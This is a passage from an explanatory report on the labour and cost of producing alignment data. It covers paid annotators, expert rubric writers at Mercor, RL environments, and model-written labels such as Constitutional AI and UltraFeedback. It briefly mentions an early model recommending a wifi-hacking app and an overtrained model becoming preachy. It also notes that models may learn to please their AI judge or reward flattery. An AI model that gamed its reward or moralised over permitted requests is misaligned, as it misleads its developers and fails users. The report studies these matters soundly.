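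About half of the annotations were left out of the final dataset. The dataset has three annotations for each of 21,362 answers, about 64,000 in total, so the annotators must have made roughly 128,000. This implies an allowance of about 2 even before counting checking time, compared with the 1.4 used for other projects. At five minutes per annotation and $30 an hour, the ratings would have taken 10,700 hours and cost $320,000.

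Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same pretrained model on four datasets, and used the RewardBench benchmark to test how often each model picked the better of two answers.

| Training data | Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 paid annotators, at least three per answer | 88.8% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 73.9% |
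| Nvidia's first HelpSteer | About 200 paid annotators, one per answer | 66.1% |

The volunteers' data did better than two of the three paid datasets. Payment alone evidently did not guarantee better data, and the large gap between Nvidia's two datasets suggests that repeated judgements and close checking mattered a great deal. HelpSteer2 also had answers from stronger models, which may explain some of its advantage. Nvidia's researchers later criticised RewardBench for containing clues that let a reward model choose correctly for the wrong reasons, so small differences in these scores mean little.

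Wang and colleagues had removed programming and non-English prompts from HelpSteer2 because their annotators could not judge them. For Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released in March 2025, the vendors recruited over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. The annotators produced 40,476 comparisons, including 8,857 on code and 8,063 in 13 languages other than English, with an agreement of 0.89 after similar filtering.

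For a typical item, annotators read about 1,000 words of conversation and answers and wrote a short justification. At 10 minutes per judgement, three judgements for each item would take about 20,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $30 an hour. Specialists probably cost more, and the estimate excludes discarded work.

Reward models trained on the data scored about 10 percentage points above the previous best results on two newer benchmarks. Labels also differed by vendor. Scale AI's annotators usually called one answer clearly better, while annotators from the vendor Translated, who handled the other languages, more often saw little difference. Nvidia's researchers suggest that the vendors had trained people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

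Because the data are public, other researchers can use them for new purposes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's separate scores to represent different tastes. It tests whether a model can choose the answer that suits a particular combination of preferences, rather than the best answer overall.

### What volunteers could and could not supply

Volunteers contributed data to OpenAssistant in a wider range of languages than the data Nvidia later bought, although many had little data. They also made the process unusually easy to inspect, because anyone can read OpenAssistant's instructions, ratings and rankings, and even the messages it filtered out as spam. By contrast, OpenAI did not disclose its labellers' instructions for o3.

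A steady supply was much harder to achieve. OpenAssistant gained contributors when YouTube videos publicised it, and Databricks' contest lasted only about a week. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, about nine times the number of messages in OpenAssistant, 35 times the number of comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference and 94 times the number of records in Dolly, although these are different kinds of item. Prizes and leaderboards can produce a burst of work, but a laboratory that needs a new batch every week must know when the data will arrive so that it can plan its training.

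Projects that didn't pay for labelling also had to accept whatever expertise their contributors had. A volunteer community can include a pharmacologist, but it can't require that person to judge 500 answers about drug interactions by a deadline. Nvidia could exclude people without the right degree because it was paying for the work.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a laboratory to use an open project to compare its newest model's answers. The project would show those answers to thousands of strangers and then publish them, giving competitors free training data, whereas contractors can sign confidentiality agreements. Even Nvidia's open data can't fully replace private comparisons, because the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models that were already popular in August 2024, seven months before the dataset's release.

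Old volunteer data can still be useful for tasks that don't depend on the latest model. When Nvidia built HelpSteer2, it needed to fill in the assistant's earlier turns in long conversations, but it couldn't use ChatGPT's original answers because of possible licensing restrictions. It instead trained its own model, partly on OpenAssistant's conversations, to write those turns.

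## Doctors, lawyers and engineers paid to write rubrics, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, frontier laboratories increasingly paid doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to spend hours on a single item, whereas labellers in most of the earlier cases spent minutes. The professional typically sets a realistic task from their own field and writes a rubric for grading it.

### Why laboratories wanted professionals

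For a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza traces the hiring of professionals to a weakness in chatbots trained on people's ratings. They had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works, so a model can learn by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so the laboratories began paying professionals to write rubrics for judging them.

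Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the same shortage from the laboratories' side in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks, most of which somebody has to make from scratch. Laboratories started with mathematics problems, which are easy to mark, and later moved into fields such as healthcare and financial modelling. Kourabi and Patel credit 18 months of OpenAI's progress to training after pretraining, because they say the company built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If they are right, OpenAI had a strong reason to buy more tasks.

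After Meta invested in Scale AI, several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for, according to Kourabi and Patel. That left room for other vendors, including Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake, through which laboratories now hire experts.

### The cuts at xAI and GlobalLogic

On the evening of 12 September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sent emails laying off at least 500 of the people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. Business Insider first reported the layoffs. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* says they affected about a third of the 1,500-person team. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* says the team was xAI's largest.

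Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes the email, in which xAI told the workers that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". They lost access to the company's systems at once, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or 30 November. xAI also announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance.

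This is a clear case of a laboratory choosing specialists over general labellers, because xAI gave that as its reason. The expansion may not have gone as planned. Miller (2026) reports in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that xAI had paused hiring specialists for Grok by June 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

Google's cuts to its raters, a month before xAI's, fit the pattern less well. In August 2025, GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, and other staffing companies dismissed more than 200 contractors who rated, edited and rewrote answers for Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI Overviews in search. WIRED first reported the dismissals. Andrew Lauzon, one of the contractors, said he asked for a reason and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project" (HR Grapevine, 2025).

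Many of these raters were specialists. Goreja (2025) writes that in 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters", who had advanced degrees in particular fields or came from jobs such as writing and teaching. An advanced degree did not protect raters from dismissal when a project shrank. Some of the dismissed workers feared that they had trained the systems that replaced them, and others alleged that the companies were trying to silence protests over pay and conditions. Either explanation could be right, or Google may have needed less of this work.

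### One rubric task from request to review

Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, Florida, trains models for Mercor after work. She earns as much from 20 hours a week at Mercor as from 40 hours in her main job, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. Her team of 40 contractors uses fictional cases to write instructions for a model. In one, the model must write the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan. The case file contains notes from interviews with the pupil and a parent, a review of the school records and a medical report.

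The request has to resemble real work, so the writer includes the documents a social worker would have and asks for the document she would have to produce. Laboratories sometimes want only requests that their models can't yet handle, which labellers call "stumpers". If a model already answers a request perfectly, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from it. Dzieza's interviewees said stumpers are harder to write than they sound, because models fail in unexpected places. In an example from 凤凰网's translation, a model that can answer advanced physics questions may tell a passenger to change trains between two lines that never meet.

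The labeller then writes the ideal answer, which vendors call a "golden output". This answer can serve as a demonstration, and writing it shows the labeller what the task requires. On some projects, the labeller also writes a document that explains each step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

The labeller then turns the answer into criteria and gives each one a weight. Here is an invented rubric for the pupil's history.

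| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Connects the hearing loss in the medical report with the fall in the pupil's grades | +10 |
| Notes that the mother and the school give different dates for the first absences | +6 |
| Names the interview or record behind each statement | +4 |
| States a diagnosis that appears in none of the documents | −10 |

An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 14 of a possible 20 points, or 70%. If it also invents a diagnosis, it drops to 4 points, or 20%. Much of the expertise goes into setting these weights. A social worker knows that a false diagnosis can follow a child through school, while a missing source is a smaller fault that a colleague can fix.

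The criteria must also be specific enough for someone else to apply. Two graders could easily disagree about whether an answer "shows understanding of the family", but they can both look for the mother's date and the school's date.

Finally, other people review the work. On Kozak's project, a second team reviews the model's answers and a third fills in more information about the training process. On other projects, labellers grade the rubrics. One simple check is to mark the ideal answer against its own rubric. If it loses points, either the answer or the rubric is wrong.

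This work takes far longer than choosing between two answers. A retail expert told Dzieza that her project first allowed eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. In the invented example at the start, 10,000 comparisons took 4,200 hours. With the same multiplier of 1.4, 10,000 tasks at three and a half to eight hours each would take 49,000 to 112,000 hours. At Mercor's average wage of $85 an hour, a writer would earn about $300 to $680 per task.

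### What OpenAI's GDPval took to make

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a collection of expert tasks that OpenAI made to measure how well models do professional work, such as preparing a tax return or editing a commercial from stock footage. The tasks are for measurement, so they are not alignment data, but they show what such material takes to produce. Kourabi and Patel say that laboratories hire the same sort of experts to make training tasks.

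The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. OpenAI collected 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by an expert in the occupation. The experts needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five on average, and the writers revised it between reviews.

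GDPval uses comparisons instead of rubrics, partly because professionals also care about things like layout and style. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, experts from the same occupation ranked two or more pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had made each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Even so, GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, on much easier material that took minutes. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since GDPval's graders could also call a tie, but experience and time clearly did not remove disagreement. When OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings.

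Patwardhan and colleagues give figures that allow an estimate of the hours, though they do not give a total. They tested seven models, took three samples from each model for each of the 220 tasks, and had three people grade every sample, which makes 13,860 comparisons.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---:|
| Doing 1,320 tasks | 7 hours each, the paper's average | 9,240 |
| Reviewing them five times | 30 to 60 minutes per review, a guess | 3,300 to 6,600 |
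| Grading 13,860 comparisons | 60 to 109 minutes each | 13,860 to 25,179 |
| Total | | about 26,000 to 41,000 |

Experts averaged 109 minutes the first time they graded a particular task, and later comparisons of the same task were probably quicker. Grading is the largest item in both cases. At the paper's median wages, 109 minutes of grading costs $86, so the upper estimate for grading alone would be about $1.2 million. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that experts this experienced probably cost more than the median.

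The time the experts spent on the tasks is uncertain. They reported how long each task takes in real life, and colleagues checked their figures. But the experts built the tasks from work they had already done, so they may not have spent all of those hours again for OpenAI. The paper also gives two different averages for the same 220 public tasks, 404 minutes in its cost analysis and nine and a half hours in its summary statistics.

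*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds a third set of times, supplied by the data company Snorkel AI. The median for the public tasks is 2.34 hours in this set and five hours in OpenAI's own statistics, so estimates of expert labour can differ by a factor of two even for the same tasks.

Models also improved very quickly on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 did so about 71% of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. As scores rise, test makers need harder tasks, which take experts longer. Snorkel AI has since made 83 tasks for *Joules-to-GDP*, each with a rubric and two finished answers, one by an unaided expert and one by an expert using AI. The median task takes 4.0 hours, and a typical task has six reference files, compared with one for GDPval.

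### Getting hired and paid at Mercor

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment site that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. The founders later changed the business because so many AI developers asked them to find professionals who could produce training data. Mercor now sells that data to a few large laboratories.

Applicants still start with an interview by an AI. A male voice named Melvin asked a copywriter, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, specific questions about her résumé. Kozak described a case she had handled, and her interviewer asked for more about the parent, much as a human supervisor would have. She was working two weeks later. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that a small percentage of applicants must share their screens to show their work.

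Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. That is hard to reconcile with the figures from Sacra quoted earlier. If Mercor has hired more than 100,000 people at that rate, at least five million must have applied, but Sacra puts its talent pool at just over 300,000. The company may count applications for individual jobs, or it may accept far more people than it says.

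Pay depends heavily on the profession. The rates below come from 2026 advertisements and articles. All are for work at Mercor except the lawyer's, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives without tying it to one vendor.

| Profession | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Civil rights lawyer | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Mint |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mint |
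| Video editor | up to $45 | Mint |
| Copywriter | from $45 | 凤凰网 |

Advertised pay also varies by vendor. For work in law, medicine and finance that was open to people in the United States, Surge AI's median advertised rate on 4 December 2026 was $300 an hour, and Volga Partners' was $24. These figures come from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares advertisements on the vendors' public job boards. Advertised rates are a poor guide to monthly earnings because they don't show how many hours of work are available.

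### Testing Mercor's headcount against its payments

The earlier estimate that Mercor's 30,000 active contractors each worked about five and a half hours a week assumed that the company paid them a total of $2 million a day.

Its reported daily payments have risen quickly. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* relayed a figure of over $1.5 million in November 2025, and Moneywise cites a Bloomberg report of more than $2 million. By August 2026 the figure was more than $4 million, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article by Lora Kelley. The next table divides seven days' payments among 30,000 people and assumes they earn $50 to $100 an hour.

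| Daily payments | Average weekly pay | Hours at $100 | Hours at $50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1.5 million | $350 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| $2 million | $467 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| $4 million | $933 | 9.3 | 18.7 |

Even the highest figure implies part-time work for the average contractor. One example is Melania Poonacha, a San Francisco doctor who works nights at a hospital and about ten hours a week for Mercor on her days off, according to El Cronista. The same average could also result from a few people working very long weeks while many get almost no work.

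The 30,000 figure is uncertain because the sources use it to count different things. Mint gives it as the number of contractors hired during 2025, Dzieza as the number working in a week, and The Star as the number paid every day. If more than 30,000 people share a week's pay, each works fewer hours than the table shows.

The total is more reliable than the average, because it doesn't depend on the headcount. At $4 million a day, Mercor pays for 280,000 to 560,000 hours of work a week. Meta's labellers spent an estimated 118,000 to 236,000 hours on all 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. A single vendor's contractors may therefore now work more hours in a week than Meta's labellers did on the entire project.

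Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told a columnist that he plans to expand the company's contractor base "by many orders of magnitude" (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026). He can't have meant this literally, since an increase of five orders of magnitude would bring the total to three billion people.

### Cancelled projects and shorter deadlines

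Katya had lost her work in content marketing after AI automated much of it. She enjoyed her first project at Mercor, as one of several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and rubrics. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Managers on that project announced in a group chat that new tasks would appear in half an hour, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A third project was almost the same as her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to make the model fail within the same time limit. According to 凤凰网, almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time limits shortened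 and pay fell as a project went on.

Bianet gives a similar account from a communications expert called Victoria, who worked for a vendor the article doesn't name. The client cut the time allowed for each task, and workers lost their pay if they ran over. The workforce also tripled. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she found three hours of work in total. She spent many more hours refreshing the page without pay.

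People who had good experiences may have been less likely to talk to a reporter. But these accounts are consistent with the part-time averages above, and demand is likely to change suddenly when a laboratory buys tasks for one training run at a time. The vendor can pass that risk on to contractors because it owes them nothing when a project stops.

Some work also goes unrecorded. Chris, a television writer, told Dzieza that he switched off the timer while reading instructions to appear faster, and that he kept working without pay when a task ran over its limit. If many people do this, the true hours are higher than Mercor's payments suggest and the real hourly wage is lower.

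Contractors also know very little about what they are making. Managers refer to the laboratory only as "the client", projects have code names, and one Mercor agreement allows people to say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. When Victoria's colleagues asked about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, their team leaders seldom answered, and some put "No DMs!" on their profiles. OpenAI's researchers had justified using a small group of labellers for InstructGPT by saying that data quality depended on talking to them. A contractor who doesn't know the purpose of a rubric has to guess how much weight to give each criterion.

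### Monitoring, lawsuits and a security breach

Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software called Insightful. According to the feature in 凤凰网, the software records their working time to the second and monitors everything they do on the computer. Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and contractors who go a few minutes without typing get a message asking whether they are still working. Such tracking suits data entry better than rubric writing, which involves a lot of reading and thinking.

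Mercor says it uses the software to confirm that people work the hours they bill and don't use AI to do the job. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint reprinted, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to criticise AI. The concern about contractors using AI is legitimate, because the laboratories are paying for human expertise.

However, tight time limits can make this problem worse. When her limit fell to three and a half hours, the retail expert turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to suggest changes that would make her request too hard for them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result, for which the laboratory presumably paid an expert's rate, sounded machine-written.

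When asked about people training AI to do their own jobs, the spokeswoman said many of Mercor's contractors already see AI as inevitable in their fields and feel a responsibility to make the models accurate. Moneywise reports that some workers complain of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle".

The monitoring also raises the question of whether the contractors are legally employees. A company isn't supposed to dictate when and how independent contractors work, and people have brought cases arguing that Mercor controls its contractors as an employer would. If courts agree, contractors may gain protections that employees already have, and expert data would probably cost more.

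Other vendors have faced similar claims. Bianet reported that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over misclassified contractors, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge AI faces class actions alleging wage theft and misclassification.

Several federal class actions against Mercor followed in the same month, after a security breach involving a third party. The breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor had this material because it interviews applicants on video and monitors contractors' screens, practices that made the breach more harmful to them.

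Screenshots are a particular worry when professionals do this work alongside a regular job, because they may capture an employer's documents. According to Slashdot, Foody had already acknowledged at a conference in late 2025 that trade secrets could be at risk because contractors submit so much work.

### RL environments

Laboratories also buy RL environments for their models to train in. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 new companies that build them, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

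Suppose a laboratory wants a model to order food online. Practising on the real site would send meals to real addresses, so a vendor builds a copy. The laboratory tells the model to repeat last week's vegetarian order but send it to the office. The model clicks and types, and after each action the software returns the updated page. At the end of each attempt, a program checks the copy's order records and rewards the model only if the dish and address are both correct, so nobody has to read or compare the results.

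Vendors hire overseas developers to imitate websites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser for the user. A copy often costs about $20,000, so a hundred would cost about $2 million. If the full $20,000 went on labour at the hypothetical billed rate of $30 an hour used earlier, it would pay for about 670 hours.

The laboratory pays for the site once and can reuse it to train later models. Comparisons like those Meta collected for Llama 2 go out of date as the model improves, so an environment is a better investment in this respect. It may still need harder tasks later, but the developers won't have to rebuild the site.

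Software can do most of the work of producing programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects on GitHub. A language model works out how to install each project, and the software runs the project's tests with and without the change. A task qualifies only if at least one test fails without the change, every failing test passes with it and nothing else breaks. That leaves 21,336 tasks, or about 5% of the changes. Another method, SWE-smith, has a model plant bugs in working code and keeps those that make a test fail. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

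Even these tasks depend on programmers who found the original bugs, fixed them and wrote the tests, often years earlier. No laboratory's budget for alignment data includes their hours. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code, which would put a price on some of that work after it was done.

Most other professions have no such archive. Software engineers can build a simulated accounting program, but accountants have to design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn a reward. Contracts for such experts usually last at least three months. People still write most rubrics, although a few companies are trying to have models write them.

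To fill some of these environments with material, Mercor has teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out office work, using their own email accounts and calendars. Each team produces a hundred or more documents about an imaginary business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A worker told Dzieza that his team had spent 16 hours a day on this for several days. Another team then used the documents to write tasks that the model failed, along with new rubrics and ideal answers. One team was called Management Consulting World No. 133, so there were probably many others.

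RL environments therefore greatly reduce the human work needed for each attempt by a model. The remaining work comes earlier, when people build the software and design the tasks. The environments don't seem to have reduced the total amount of human work so far. Mercor's reported daily payments more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026, and higher wages are unlikely to explain all of that increase.

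The work may not last for any one profession. Dzieza's feature, as excerpted by Longreads, includes the prediction that each job will continue only until machines can imitate it, and that people who spent years acquiring their expertise will eventually have no more skills to sell. Kozak has some reason to be less worried, because her tasks for Mercor cover the paperwork, and she thinks about 70% of effective social work lies in human contact with a family.

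## Labels written by models instead of people

Much of a labeller's work is reading and judging text, which a language model can also do. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found that models could make many ordinary comparisons about as usefully as people and far more cheaply. Developers have since added programs that check answers automatically, and in 2026 Anthropic had models run whole alignment experiments. An organisation without Meta's budget can therefore do a lot without hiring labellers. People still have to decide what the model should aim for, though, and in many fields only an expert can tell whether an answer is right.

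### Constitutional AI

Anthropic at first used crowdworkers' comparisons to teach its assistants to avoid harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model make those comparisons instead, guided by a short list of principles they called a constitution.

The researchers started with a model that had been trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking the wifi. The model produced four revisions for each prompt, each guided by a principle drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with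 ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model chose between them according to a principle, such as which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer, so a label could show a 60% preference for one answer instead of just which was preferred. They trained a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

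| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Principles for each stage | 16 | 0 |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

People still made 43% of the comparisons. If each comparison takes a person 5 to 10 minutes, as assumed for Llama 2, the model's comparisons saved about 15,000 to 30,000 hours of labour, while the human ones took about 11,000 to 23,000. Crowdworkers also made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

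Those crowdworkers judged the new model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and only slightly less helpful. However, the test favoured the new model. When Anthropic collected the older human labels, it had asked workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, which trained the other model to give replies like "I can't answer that". By the time of the test, Anthropic no longer wanted such replies, and it told workers to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections.

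A developer who changes a written principle can have a model relabel everything, whereas changing the instructions for human labellers means paying for the labels again. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage overreaction after too much training made their model preachy and it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The answers seemed to improve.

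### Human and model labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested the two kinds of label more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a large PaLM 2 model compare them again. They then trained a small PaLM 2 model with each set of labels and asked people to judge the results against a version that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

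| Result | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models with each other, they split evenly on summaries and 52 to 48 on helpful dialogue. Both models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and people tend to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length reduced the 73% and 71% to 61% and 59%, but the two kinds of label still performed about equally well.

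The model labels did this well even though, on summaries, the reward model trained on them predicted people's choices only 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. Agreement with people is evidently an imperfect guide to how useful a set of labels will be in training.

Lee and colleagues estimate that a model label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The model figure is the price at the time of running GPT-4 twice, each time with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. The human figure applies Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words to a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the system or training annotators. The labels in the experiment came from PaLM 2, so the $0.06 estimate is for a different model from the one that produced the results.

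The price of a human label matches the upper estimate for Llama 2 in *The Economics of Alignment*, and it is probably too low for the same reason. At the hypothetical $30 an hour, a five-minute human comparison would cost $2.50, about forty times the price of a model's. At six cents per comparison, a model could have labelled all 1.4 million of Meta's pairs for Llama 2 for about $85,000. The human labels probably cost a few million dollars.

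### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to show that a developer needs very little alignment data of any kind. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They hypothesised that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so alignment mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

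"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used 1,000 demonstrations. The researchers selected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, took 50 from an existing research collection and wrote 200 themselves. If each of those 200 took an hour, the writing would have been about five weeks of full-time work for one person. Unpaid users of public websites wrote most of the other answers.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems, and judged them equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by a model, so a small set of carefully chosen human answers beat a much larger synthetic one. In further tests, adding examples without making the prompts more varied helped little.

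But a 43% result also means that people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA did worse on safety, answering four of ten malicious test prompts unsafely after training on data with only 13 harmful or malicious prompts. Zhou and colleagues also admit that writing varied prompts and good answers in a consistent style is laborious. LIMA is good evidence that a few hundred hours of work can produce a pleasant assistant, but much weaker evidence that they can produce a safe product.

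### Open recipes built on model labels

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a model to produce more comparisons than most academic groups could afford to buy. They collected 63,967 instructions from public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique.

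This produced 255,864 scored answers, which convert into about 340,000 pairs. At five minutes an answer, people would have taken about 21,000 hours to score them, which would have cost $640,000. Cui and colleagues released the data and used it to train a 13-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on average across three benchmarks. GPT-4 also judged the answers in those benchmarks, so the model may have learned to give the kind of answers that GPT-4 in particular rates highly.

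A year later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI published *Tülu 3*, a complete recipe for turning a pretrained model into a chat model, including the data and code. They started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and combined public data with new synthetic data. To make comparisons, they paired their own model's answers with those of other models. Several of their comparison datasets have UltraFeedback in their names.

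Meta had made its own chat version of the same pretrained model, so the two sets of alignment data can be compared fairly closely. On tests chosen by the non-profit institute that built it, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2, compared with 74.1 for Meta's version and 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The institute thus matched the work of Meta, which had employed human annotators on a large scale, but it still depended on Meta's pretraining, which it could not have afforded to repeat.

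### Rewards checked by a program

As with the programming tasks described earlier, a program can check the answers to many mathematics problems without a person or another model judging them. If the correct answer is 42, the program compares the model's final number with 42 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Lambert and colleagues called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and used it as the last step of their training recipe. Scores for their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, show what each kind of training contributed.

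| After this step | Average of all tests | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5 | 63.4 | 30.4 |
| Training on comparisons | 79.6 | 59.9 | 49.8 |
| Rewards checked by a program | 80.7 | 67.3 | 51.4 |

Comparisons made the model much better at chat but slightly worse at mathematics. The checked rewards more than reversed the loss in mathematics and barely changed the model's chat.

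*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more ambitious use of the same idea. DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, without demonstrations, rewarding it only for correct answers and for using the required format. It learned to reason well, but its writing was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of conversational examples before using rewards based on checked answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers.

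DeepSeek had used programs to train R1 to solve problems, but the programs couldn't check whether the model was polite or whether a request was dangerous. DeepSeek still needed one more round of training to make R1 helpful and harmless, using reward models trained on preferences.

### Mixing human and model labels

A laboratory can use both human and model labels, but simply pooling them has brought little benefit. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on both, the resulting summaries were no better than with human labels alone.

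Cui and colleagues added public human datasets to their GPT-4 scores. This raised their reward model's average accuracy at predicting people's choices from 66.8% to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came on tests drawn from those same datasets. On WebGPT's comparisons, which they had kept out of training, accuracy only rose from 65.1% to 65.2%, so the human labels had mostly taught the reward model the tastes of the groups who made them.

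The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title) treats model labels as a cheap but biased substitute for human ones. It describes work from the same year that combines many model labels with a little high-quality human data, with mathematical guarantees of recovering people's preferences.

A developer can use a small sample of human labels to correct a much larger set of model labels. For example, if a model prefers the longer answer in 70% of a million pairs, and people prefer it in only 55% of a sample of 1,000 of those pairs, the model overrates length by about 15 percentage points, give or take three. The developer can then mark down long answers to compensate. At five minutes per pair, people would take 83 hours to label the sample and 83,000 hours to label all million pairs. This method corrects only the faults that somebody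 has thought to measure, so a developer who never checks for flattery won't find it this way.

### Objections and replies

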